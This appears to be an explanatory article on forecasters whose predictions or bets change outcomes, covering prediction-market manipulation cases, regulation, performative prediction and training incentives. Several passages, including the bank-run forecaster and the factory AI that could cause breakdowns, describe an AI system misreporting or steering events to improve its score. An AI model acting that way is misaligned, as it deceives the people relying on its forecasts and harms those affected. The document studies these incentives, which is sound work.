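| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer with pricing power, before the sale | Gains from a higher risk | Gains from a lower risk |
| Insurer that has already sold the policy | Gains from a lower risk | Gains from a lower risk |
| Forecaster with a Brier reward, before reporting | Gains from a lower risk | Gains from a higher risk |

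Only the insurer that has already sold the policy wants fewer fires in both cases.

### Employees who bet on their own projects

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who holds a contract gains an average of one cent for every percentage point they add to the event's probability. They are in much the same position as a forecaster who has already committed to a prediction.

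Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model a company that lets employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Managers want to learn the chance of success from the market price. But the employees also work on the project, so each can raise or lower that chance.

The employees start with different opinions and private information. Each sees the market price, then chooses how much to bet and how far to push the project towards success or failure. Pushing it further takes more effort, and pushing it towards failure takes as much effort as pushing it equally far towards success. The model leaves out bonuses and careers, so employees care about the project only because of their bets.

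As one would expect, people who bet on success help the project and people who bet against it do the opposite. With constant absolute risk aversion, the value to an employee of pushing slightly harder has a simple form:

marginal benefit = (*π* − *p*)/*A*

Here *π* is the employee's estimate of the chance of success, *p* is the market price, and *A* measures how cautious the employee is. If the result is negative, the employee gains from pushing towards failure. An employee who agrees with the price does not bet and so has no reason to interfere, but one who disagrees strongly has a large bet to protect.

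The two sides' efforts need not cancel out. Suppose two equally cautious employees put the chance of success at 40% and 10%, after allowing for everything they have learned and for each other's interference. In the model, the price settles at about 21%. The optimist's estimate is 19 points from the price and the pessimist's is 11, so the optimist pushes harder and the project becomes more likely to succeed. If the cost of pushing rises with the square of the effort, about three-quarters of their combined effort cancels out and is wasted.

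Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that two equally cautious traders will, on balance, push a project towards success when the price is below 50% and towards failure when it is above 50%. This is because a given push changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%, so the trader whose estimate is closer to 50% gains more from the same effort. Together they therefore make the project less predictable, although they never move its chance of success past 50%. A single forecaster with a Brier reward would make it more predictable.

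If a company's projects usually finish on time, a market on one of them would therefore make delay more likely. Most employees also have a job and perhaps a bonus that depend on success, and adding these incentives to the model would favour the optimists. The model also assumes that traders ignore their own influence on the price. Ottaviani and Sørensen did not measure how much interference happens in real companies.

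The market price in their model is still a good forecast because it reflects the interference. Managers get an accurate estimate of the event's probability, but the market itself has changed that probability.

### When two people decide the result

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, examine a smaller group with more power over the outcome. Alice and Bob each have private information about a proposal, and each will vote yes (1) or no (0). A contract pays the average of the two votes, so it is worth 0, ½ or 1. Alice can trade before the vote, and Bob may get to trade after her.

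The price starts at 0.5. Each trader moves it to a new value and later receives the new price's score minus the old price's score. With the Brier reward, a trader makes money by moving the price closer to the final result and loses money by moving it further away.

Suppose Alice raises the price to 0.75. She will then vote yes, because a higher result is better for her. Bob has two sensible responses:

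- He can raise the price to 1 and vote yes. The result is 1, and he earns (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625.
- He can lower the price to 0.5 and vote no. The result is ½, and he earns (0.75 − 0.5)² = 0.0625.

If Alice had set a price above 0.75, Bob would have earned more by voting against her, and she would have lost money. If she had set a lower price, he would have voted with her but taken a larger share of the profit. A price of 0.75 therefore earns her the most she can get while keeping him willing to vote with her. She earns 0.1875, he earns 0.0625, and both vote yes regardless of what they privately know about the proposal.

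Chakraborty and Das show that this collusive equilibrium arises when Bob is likely enough to trade. The final price is then perfectly accurate, because Bob sets it when he already knows how both of them will vote. But the price contains almost no information about the proposal's merits, which a measure of accuracy would not reveal.

The other equilibrium arises when Bob probably won't trade. The model assumes that he votes honestly in this case, so Alice does best by predicting his vote. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that he favours the proposal, and he is certain not to trade, she sets the price at 0.875. Observers can infer her private information from this price.

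The second equilibrium is fragile. With the Brier reward and Alice's 75% estimate, it holds only if the probability that Bob will trade is at most 4.6%. A 5% chance is enough to make Alice choose the collusive price.

Chakraborty and Das describe their two-person game as a worst case and do not apply it to large elections, where one vote hardly matters. It is more relevant to a committee vote or a software release date. It also shows why judging the factory's AI system by its forecasting record is risky, since a system that controls the machines could predict every breakdown correctly by causing them.

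### People who changed the event

Prediction markets have grown fast enough to supply real examples. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026 (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*). There were more than 8,000 listed contracts in May 2026, compared with about 220 in all of 2021 (Macey and Enriques, 2026, *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*). Many of these contracts are on outcomes that one person can decide.

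In February 2026 George Santos, a former US congressman, traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates these exchanges, found that he had posted misleading statements about his plans to move the price in his favour. An order of 31 July 2026 required him to give up $17,569.98, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stop trading for three years. He could also have profited without misleading anyone, by buying one side and then attending or staying away to match his bet.

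Sport offers many similar opportunities. In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that associates could win bets on their speed and result. Macey and Enriques point out that this is hard to detect because pitchers often miss the strike zone anyway. Fixing a whole game is harder because many other players affect who wins.

In a more light-hearted case, people bet on which words the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange would use in a call with investors, and he read out the entire list. This did not do much harm except to those who had bet against the words, but the bets could hardly have forecast anything except what he would choose to say.

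### Tampering with the measurement

Researchers used to be fairly relaxed about manipulation in prediction markets, for a reason Macey and Enriques summarise. Someone who buys contracts just to push up their price has to pay more than they are worth. Better-informed traders can sell to the manipulator at the inflated price, and the contract eventually pays according to what happened. Past attempts to manipulate political betting markets mostly had brief effects.

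That protection fails if the manipulator can also change the number that decides the bet. Dai and colleagues found strong evidence of this in a Polymarket contract, launched on 12 February 2026, that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Anyone can influence that price by buying or selling Bitcoin.

Suppose a trader holds 50,000 contracts that each pay $1 if Bitcoin rises over a set period, and seconds before the period ends, the price is slightly below where it started. The trader can collect $50,000 by buying enough Bitcoin to push the price above the starting level. The trader can then sell the Bitcoin, probably at a small loss because the price falls back. The scheme is profitable if that loss is less than $50,000.

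This kind of manipulation falls between changing the event and falsifying the record. The price really rises, but only for a moment, and the contract uses that brief price to measure where Bitcoin is heading.

Dai and colleagues looked for the pattern on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract's launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each period jumped by about 50%. The jump was almost four times as large in the 6% of periods when the bet was close to even and a small push could decide it as in the others. In these close periods, the price then reversed by about a quarter within ten seconds, whereas a price change caused by real news would normally last.

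They next classified about 1,600 periods as manipulated. These were the tenth of periods with the largest late bursts of trading relative to the period's usual level. In some of them, the market gave one side at least a 90% chance of winning just before the end. When the burst of trading went against that favored side, it lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. A large late sale tends to lower the price whatever the seller's motive, so some of these losses may not be due to deliberate manipulation.

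Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could also see which accounts profited. They identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as probable manipulators. In the manipulated periods, these accounts made $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. The probable manipulators about broke even in the other periods. These gains and losses came from a single contract over about two months.

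The 821 accounts are those that made money when manipulation seemed to be happening, so some of their owners may have been lucky. The trading could also be legitimate in principle, since a dealer who has sold these contracts might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. But Dai and colleagues argue that a dealer would do this gradually during the five minutes. A dealer would also have little risk left to offset once one side was almost certain to win, yet large late trades still overturned the result in many such cases.

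The best evidence came from a rule change. On 14 August 2026, Polymarket stopped settling the contract on the price at a single moment and began using the average over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. The suspicious pattern largely disappeared. Dai and colleagues applied their method to the 79 days before the change and found 921 probable manipulators who had made $7.4 million. The same accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

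Traders who had been lucky in the first period would also have done worse in the second, so the fall in profits somewhat overstates the effect. But luck does not explain why the bursts of late trading faded at the same time. The manipulators do not seem to have adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute.

A longer contract helps too. In Polymarket's fifteen-minute version, which had the same settlement rule, late trading rose by only 7% and the price did not reverse. More ordinary trading takes place in fifteen minutes, so the result is less often close enough for last-minute trades to decide it.

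The manipulation also harmed people who had not bet. In Dai and colleagues' model, other Bitcoin traders cannot tell a purchase meant to push up the price from one made by someone with real information, so the price reflects Bitcoin's value less accurately. The manipulator cannot push the price in every close period, because sellers on the Bitcoin exchange would learn to ignore late purchases and pushing would stop working.

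### Pressing the person who reports the result

Bettors can also pressure whoever reports the result, as they did with the journalist Emanuel Fabian over his report of a missile strike in March 2026. Harford observes that Fabian had become the referee without agreeing to it.

An exchange can forbid referees, athletes and its own staff from trading, but such a ban would not have protected Fabian, who had no bet. Basing the result on several independent reports might have helped, because changing one of them would be worth less, just as pushing up the price of Bitcoin for ten seconds is worth less when the settlement price is an average over a minute. But there are few independent reports in the first hours after a missile strike, and a bettor with enough at stake could threaten more than one journalist.

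Harford compares the harm a contract might cause with the value of its forecast. Kalshi or Polymarket may give a useful estimate of the chance that the head of the US central bank will be arrested, because an arrest would matter. In December 2025, people could also bet on whether he would say "Good afternoon" at a press conference. That contract provides almost no useful information, but it still gives someone a reason to bribe or threaten him.

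### Traders who only knew the answer

Some of the best-known prosecutions involve people who allegedly knew the result and had no need to change it. In May 2026, federal prosecutors and the CFTC brought cases against a Google engineer who had allegedly looked up the company's unpublished list of the year's most popular searches. He made about $1.2 million trading 23 related contracts. A month earlier, prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about a covert operation to make more than $409,000.

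If the allegations are true, both men betrayed an employer's trust. The soldier's trades might also have alerted an enemy. But the engineer's bets did not make anyone search for anything, and they probably moved the market's forecast closer to the truth. Prosecutors in these cases must establish where the information came from and whether the trader had a duty to keep it secret, questions that matter much less when a pitcher throws badly on purpose.

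### What regulators have done

US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It also lets the CFTC prohibit contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and illegal activity if they are against the public interest. In May 2024 the agency proposed treating every contract in these five categories as against the public interest. It withdrew that plan in February 2026, under a new chairman.

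On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a more permissive rule. Gayed (2026) describes how it works in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The agency first decides whether a contract "involves" one of the five activities. A contract does so only if its payment depends on whether, or how far, that activity occurs. If it does, the agency decides whether that particular contract is against the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

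The agency's June proposal, which set out the same two steps, suggests how it will use this discretion. According to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026), the proposal favours sports contracts on aggregate results, such as a final score or a season's statistics, over contracts that depend on one person's actions or on pure chance. The Washington Examiner's *War, high school football, and refs* (2026) lists contracts on war, high-school football and referees among those that would probably not win approval. This matches the theory reasonably well, since a referee has far more control over the next penalty than any one player has over the season.

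The exchanges do much of the day-to-day policing. In early 2026 the two largest barred political candidates from trading on their own races, athletes from trading on their own leagues, and employees from trading on contracts tied to their employers. Such bans are hard to enforce if an exchange does not know who its traders are, and even if it does, a candidate could ask a friend to place the bet. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027.

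On 3 December the CFTC also proposed limits on how exchanges advertise to the public, including a ban on undisclosed payments to influencers. These limits would protect inexperienced traders but do little to stop someone who has already placed a bet from influencing the result.

### Should regulators ban the contract or punish the trader?

In August 2026, before the final rule, Macey and Enriques argued that regulators should concentrate on what traders can control. They would keep "corruption-prone" contracts, whose result a market participant can materially influence directly or through other people, off exchanges. Their examples include contracts on the first pitch of a baseball game, a politician's attendance at a speech, the words an executive uses and whether a particular website will go down.

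Their model is an old rule of insurance law. In 1774 the British Parliament made life insurance void if the buyer had no *insurable interest*, which broadly means that the buyer would not suffer a real loss if the insured person died. A widow who receives a payment after her husband's death recovers part of her loss, but a stranger who has insured him gains from his death and has a reason to hasten it. The stranger's policy is void whether or not he acts on that reason.

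Macey and Enriques think that prediction markets need the same approach because it is so hard to prove in court that someone changed an event on purpose. Preventing bets on the next pitch removes the need to work out why the pitcher missed. They also think little is lost by not having a forecast of a single pitch. But they would keep contracts on US interest rates, even though only twelve people set those rates, because businesses can use the contracts to protect themselves against a change.

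They would allow other exceptions too. A reality show is easy to rig, but the culprit is fairly easy to catch, so a ban is less necessary. An exchange could also make a doubtful contract acceptable by adding safeguards, such as independent checks on the result or limits on the size of bets. The new settlement rule for the Bitcoin contract is a good reason to consider such changes before a ban.

Macey and Enriques would leave informed traders largely free to trade in prediction markets. Companies raise money on the stock market and many households rely on it for their savings, so there are good reasons to protect it from insiders even if this makes prices slightly less accurate. A prediction market, by contrast, mainly produces forecasts, which are accurate because people with better information or judgement bet against people with worse. A general ban on using private information would drive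 away the people who make the forecasts useful.

They do not defend stealing secrets. Google owned the search rankings, so existing rules against misusing an employer's information already cover its engineer's alleged conduct. The people who bet against him had no right to that information, and in this view they have no more claim to protection than people who lose to a better analyst. Trading records alone cannot show whether a successful bettor stole information or forecast well.

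This argument is strongest for events like hurricanes, which no trader can influence. It is weaker when ordinary traders leave because they keep losing to insiders, since the insiders then have nobody to bet against. Macey and Enriques accept that this can happen but expect exchanges to deal with it, because exchanges lose business when customers leave.

Turk, Holden and Haugh, whom Macey and Enriques cite, prefer instead to punish manipulation after it happens. They would treat influencing the result of one's own bet as an automatic violation and enforce the rule aggressively. This would preserve more contracts and might work well against someone like Santos, who traded on his own attendance. It would probably be less effective against a bad pitch or anonymous threats to a journalist.

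Neither approach completely separates knowledge from control. Chakraborty and Das note that people are often well informed because they can influence the outcome. A congressional aide knows how a vote is likely to go partly because the aide is helping to arrange it. Banning a contract on that vote would remove the temptation, but it would also deprive the public of one of the better-informed forecasts.

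The loss would be greater still for a company that wants to know whether a project will be late, because the people working on it are the ones worth asking. The company could compromise by limiting their bets. An employee with 100 contracts that each pay $1 if the project is late gains only $1 on average by making a delay one percentage point more likely, which is hardly a reason to sabotage the project. But such small bets may also give employees little reason to find out whether the project will be late.

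## Forecasts that change events by being believed

The pitcher who throws badly and the trader who buys Bitcoin in the last ten seconds both act on the event directly. A forecaster that can only publish a number may still change what happens, because people read the number and react to it, which is called *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a research survey, gives the example of a navigation service that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Other forecasts make themselves come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a website that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

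### Forecasts that are still right after people react

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people's reactions to an authoritative forecast would falsify it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a way around the problem. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a *fixed point*, a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it.

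Let *q* be the published probability of an event and *f*(*q*) the event's actual probability after publication. A fixed point is a forecast for which *f*(*q*) = *q*. At least one exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. Since *f*(0) can't be below 0 and *f*(1) can't be above 1, the graph of *f* starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so a continuous graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

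Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a learning algorithm can find accurate forecasts of this kind efficiently without knowing *f* in advance. This holds even if people's reactions jump, provided the algorithm can add some randomness to its forecasts. But accuracy alone may be of little use. If an event's probability always equals whatever the forecaster announces, forecasts of 50% and 0% are both accurate, but only the 0% forecast lets people know what will happen.

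### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In their example,

*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the system earns a Brier reward, some of its options are:

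| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.922 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

The 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper prints 65% instead, the actual chance rises to 66%. If it then prints 66%, the chance rises again, and so on up to 90%. If the first forecast is slightly below 60%, the same process lowers the chance to 10%.

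Depositors would much rather have a 10% chance of a run than a 90% chance, but the system's expected reward is 0.91 for both. The Brier reward depends only on the forecast and the result, and a run that is 90% likely is as predictable as one that is 10% likely. The newspaper's forecast could therefore be equally accurate whether it saved the bank or ruined it.

The system can do better than either by exaggerating. Its expected reward is highest when it forecasts that a run is certain. This forecast overstates the risk by about five points, but it also frightens more depositors into withdrawing, which makes the run easier to predict.

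### Why the honest forecast rarely scores best

The problem extends beyond this example, in which depositors react strongly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, people could react so that the only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 almost never has the highest expected score.

A very small misreport barely lowers the forecaster's expected score, because that score peaks at the true probability and is nearly flat around the peak. But the misreport also shifts the event's probability a little, and the forecaster gains if the shift makes the event more predictable. If the misreport is small enough, this gain exceeds the loss.

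With a Brier reward, the expected reward is 1 − *q*² + *f*(*q*)(2*q* − 1). Setting its derivative to zero shows that the best forecast, if it is strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

*q* − *f*(*q*) = *f*′(*q*)(*q* − ½)

The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, *f*′(*q*) measures the forecaster's influence, which is how far the probability moves for each one-point change in the forecast. The error is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the forecast is 50%.

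In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies two kinds of reaction. In the "drift" model, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose an event starts with a 30% chance and its probability moves a fifth of the way. The best-scoring forecast is then 23.3%, which lowers the actual chance to 28.7%. The forecaster misleads its readers by more than five points to raise its expected reward from 0.790 to 0.793. The best-scoring forecasts in this model are too low for events that are less likely than not and too high for events more likely than not.

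In Chan's "reversion" model, a confident forecast makes the result less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems unbeatable stay at home. The bias is then reversed, and the forecaster does best by giving a less confident forecast than its original estimate. Readers therefore cannot correct for the bias unless they know how everyone else will react.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions. In 948 simulations, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another would produce an error of about that size. In a quarter of the simulations, the error was above 0.138. But a change in the simulated forecast could typically move the outcome probabilities by more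 than half as much, which is far more influence than most forecasters have.

### Can a better scoring rule solve the problem?

For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can in principle reduce this error. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule in which an honest forecaster's expected score grows exponentially with the event's probability *q*, as e^(*Kq*). The error in the highest-scoring forecast is then the forecaster's influence divided by *K*. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the probability by 0.2 points, the error can be up to ten percentage points under the Brier reward, but only one point under an exponential rule with *K* = 20.

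This accuracy requires very uneven penalties. With *K* = 20, a misreport of a given size lowers the forecaster's expected score about nine million times as much near 90% as near 10%. An AI system trained with this rule would have little incentive to learn to predict unlikely events well. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that limits the error this tightly has the same kind of defect. The rule also still favours one end of the scale. If *q* is the chance of a bank run, the rule rewards the 90% fixed point more than the 10% one, unless the principal reverses the formula.

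With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast of a single probability can only be too high or too low, and the exponential rule penalizes both mistakes heavily relative to what the forecaster can gain. But if the bank might survive, merge or fail, the forecaster can also shift probability among the three, and under any proper rule some of these shifts hardly affect its expected score. If one of them leads readers to make a well-rewarded outcome more likely, the forecaster gains from it.

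Chan proposes dropping the reward for accuracy. The forecaster receives a fixed salary, and an auditor may penalise it for misreporting. The further the forecast is from the truth, the more likely the auditor is to notice. Honesty then minimises the expected penalty without reducing the forecaster's salary.

This could work for a human expert whose documents a court can demand, but Chan admits it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The auditor also needs an independent estimate of the true probability, and the fixed salary gives the forecaster no reason to do research.

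Another difficulty is that Chan counts a forecast as honest if it matches the event's probability *before* publication. That forecast is also a fixed point in the drift model, but not in the reversion model. In that model, if a candidate starts with a 90% chance of winning and the forecaster says so, the chance falls to about 64%. A forecast of about 78% would still be right after publication. Chan's rule would reward the forecaster for publishing 90%, even though readers would be wrong to rely on it.

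Another approach keeps the scoring rule but stops the system from taking its own influence into account. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means predicting the world better as it is, from *steering*, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly publishes a forecast, sees how often runs occur, and adjusts the next forecast to match. This process involves only learning, and if reactions are not too strong, it settles at a fixed point, where the forecast matches how often runs occur. In the bank example, the forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The final forecast is accurate in both cases, but the bank's risk of a run depends on the newspaper's first forecast.

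Other proposals use conditional forecasts or pairs of competing forecasters, which change the payment rules more substantially.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* presents these worries informally. A company builds a machine that can predict almost anything and trains it only to be accurate. An intern objects that the machine's answers will shape events. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy them and they will rise, so the machine will have to choose among predictions, any of which would come true if it made them. The darkest possibility in the story is a world of permanent oppression, which would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

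The characters disagree about whether this would happen. A mathematician points out that the machine learns by fitting its answers to past observations, so it may never settle on a self-fulfilling prediction. An economist compares it to a prediction market, where someone can profit by betting on an unlikely event and then causing it. This would make the world less predictable, the opposite of what the intern fears. The story leaves the argument open, which is reasonable because the answer depends on how the machine learns and which outcomes benefit its parts. In the bank example, the same reactions lead to different forecasts depending on whether the system maximises its score or adjusts to past results.

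### Has anything like this happened?

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (Sempere, 2020) collects cases that resemble the story. They differ in whether the forecaster had anything to gain from changing the event:

| Case | What may have changed | Did the forecaster stand to gain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traders on the betting site PredictIt allegedly published a fake Senate poll | The market price, and perhaps a celebrity's interest in running | Yes, by trading against people who believed it |
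| Contestants predicting whether scientific studies would replicate coordinated their answers | The contest scores, but not the studies | Yes, from prizes |
| An investor bought into troubled companies and replaced their managers | The companies' profits | Yes, from the shares |
| Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a very high chance of winning in 2016 | Turnout and officials' decisions | Apparently not |
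| Researchers warned in 2014 of 1.4 million Ebola cases | The international response | Not from accuracy, since the response made the number wrong |
| Governments imposed permanent surnames | How easily officials could tax and conscript people | Yes, but from taxes and soldiers, not from accuracy |

The fake poll showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. A contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Someone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at the bottom and made seven cents a contract by evening. The motive is uncertain, however, because a political scientist who followed the episode thought the creators mainly wanted to fool the press.

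The 2016 election is a better example of a side effect. Sempere suggests that overconfident forecasts may have reduced turnout enough to make Clinton lose, but offers little evidence. The evidence is more direct for James Comey, the FBI director, who later acknowledged that assuming Clinton would win was a factor in his decision to tell Congress he had reopened an investigation into her emails. Forecasts may have contributed to that assumption, though they weren't designed to.

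The Ebola forecast assumed that nobody would do anything more to stop the epidemic. It became a "call to arms", and the worst case did not happen. If the forecasters had been paid a Brier reward for predicting a disaster, they would have lost money by warning people effectively. A reward for accuracy can therefore discourage useful influence as well as encourage harmful influence.

None of these cases clearly shows a forecaster steering events to improve its accuracy. The surnames example comes closest to making the world more predictable, and Sempere asks readers for more examples of that type. Side effects, however, seem common and need no incentive.

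### Accurate predictions that make treatment worse

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a medical example of how a prediction's effect on events could do harm. They imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then treats only the patients predicted to live longest, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

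Some made-up numbers show why the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake. Suppose there are 100 patients of each type, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to the survival of those with slow-growing tumours:

| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Model's discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before (everyone treated) | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| After (only slow-growing tumours treated) | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

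*Discrimination* is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Discrimination improves because 20 more patients die, all in the group for which the model predicted a worse outcome. A hospital that kept whichever model discriminated best after deployment would keep this one, even though the model has no goals.

A good model can look worse for the same reason. If doctors respond to a prediction of high risk by treating the patient successfully, the prediction turns out wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that made no difference. They assume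 that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact about each patient, so the result may not hold as neatly in real hospitals.

The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors' own predictions can cause similar problems. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 people in a coma after their hearts had stopped and restarted. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Small groups of experts reviewed each death and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if life support had continued. In 63.8% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% of cases all of them did.

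Most of these chances were small, with every expert putting the chance below 10% in 85.8% of cases. The estimates are also opinions about something nobody can observe. In the 36% of cases where all the experts saw less than a 1% chance, the doctors' pessimism probably changed only when and how the patient died. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such predictions as self-fulfilling too, because they prevent doctors from learning whether the predictions were right. If a hospital trains a model on all these deaths as though they were inevitable, the model will be too pessimistic about similar patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves the model with less to learn from.

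### Market prices as public signals

Prediction markets publish their forecasts continuously, and journalists quote them. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a public price can coordinate behaviour even if it persuades few people directly. Many donors may privately doubt that a candidate can win, but each keeps giving because the others are still giving. When the price falls, they all learn at once that the others have doubts too.

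After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the chance of Biden withdrawing implied by the price on Polymarket rose from about 19% to 50% within roughly a day. Nechepurenko thinks party leaders and journalists came to judge Biden's prospects partly by this price. But they had also watched the debate, and nobody knows what they would have done without the market. Nechepurenko accepts that the size of the effect is still an open question.

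Nechepurenko proposes an index of how strongly a price change should affect people's behaviour, based on whether the change lasts, whether traders agree and how many of them caused it. Trump's price rose by about 11 points after the debate but was only 2 points above its starting level four hours later. It rose by a similar amount after the July assassination attempt, and that rise lasted, so the index predicts a much stronger effect on behaviour. The idea is plausible, but Nechepurenko has no direct data on how concentrated the trading was and does not test the index against what donors or voters did.

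If prices influence events, a manipulator who overpays for contracts to push up their price is less likely to lose money, because the higher price makes the event more likely.

### How much influence is enough to matter?

Most forecasts probably have little effect on what they predict. A weather forecast does not change the weather, and few voters know the prediction market odds for their local council. If a ten-point change in a forecast moves the probability of the outcome by only a tenth of a point, the best-scoring forecast under a Brier reward is wrong by at most half a percentage point. Such a forecaster also cannot choose between a good fixed point and a bad one, because there can be more than one only if a one-point change in the forecast somewhere moves the probability by at least a point.

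This is a good reply for most individual forecasts, but a forecast's influence may be weak in ordinary times and strong when a bank is already in trouble. Influence also grows with the forecaster's audience. Morgenstern already saw that a single dominant forecast would have more effect than several competing ones, and a navigation service that millions of people use can reroute a city's traffic. A small error in a forecast can also do a lot of harm if it slightly changes the probability of an outcome for millions of people.

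To decide whether a forecaster's influence matters, one would have to measure how the outcome changes with the published forecast when everything else stays the same, looking above all for a range where the outcome moves by more than the forecast does. One would also need to know how much each possible outcome harms the people it affects, since the forecaster's score does not measure that.

Comparing outcomes after high and low forecasts is not enough to measure the forecasts' influence, because a newspaper will mostly predict runs on banks that are already weak. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that researchers need a record of the predictions people saw, and usually some variation in those predictions that doesn't come from the cases being predicted. A navigation service could create this variation by making small random changes to some of its estimated travel times. Van Amsterdam and colleagues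 recommend giving a medical model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then comparing how their patients fare. A newspaper can hardly publish random forecasts of bank runs, so influence may be hardest to measure for the events where it could do the most damage.

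## Whether trained AI systems learn to change what they predict

The calculations so far show which forecasts and actions would earn a predictor the most. A trained AI system may not choose them, because training only makes behaviour that scored well more likely, and some high-scoring behaviour may never occur during training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. That incentive is *revealed* if the training method would teach the behaviour to a model with enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it would not. A model might still not *pursue* a revealed incentive, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

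### Training on questions that are already resolved

Suppose the factory trains its forecasting model on last year's failure log. The training program compares each forecast *q* with the result *x* (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). With a Brier reward, it adjusts the forecast in proportion to

2(*x* − *q*)

It therefore raises *q* if the machine failed and lowers it if the machine kept running. This gives the model no direct reward for interference, because its prediction now cannot change whether a machine broke last March.

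The calculation changes if the forecast can influence the event. Let *f*(*q*) be the probability of failure once the system has forecast *q*, as in the bank-run example. The expected reward then rises with *q* at the rate

2(*f*(*q*) − *q*) + *f*′(*q*)(2*q* − 1)

The first term corresponds to what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, and the second to steering. For a log of past failures, *f*′(*q*) is zero, so the second term vanishes. Even with live events, a training program that treats each result as fixed uses only the first term.

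Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language models as agents, can teach a system both to predict outcomes accurately and to change them. The system tries different forecasts, and training reinforces the ones that score best. If some forecasts score well because they help to bring about the predicted result, training reinforces those too.

The slope of the reward is called the *gradient*, and most training consists of small steps along it. Hudson lists four ways in which a model might come to choose forecasts for their effects, even if nobody deliberately puts the second term into the gradient:

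- The model searches through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.
- Something other than the gradient, such as competition between models, selects the ones that score best.
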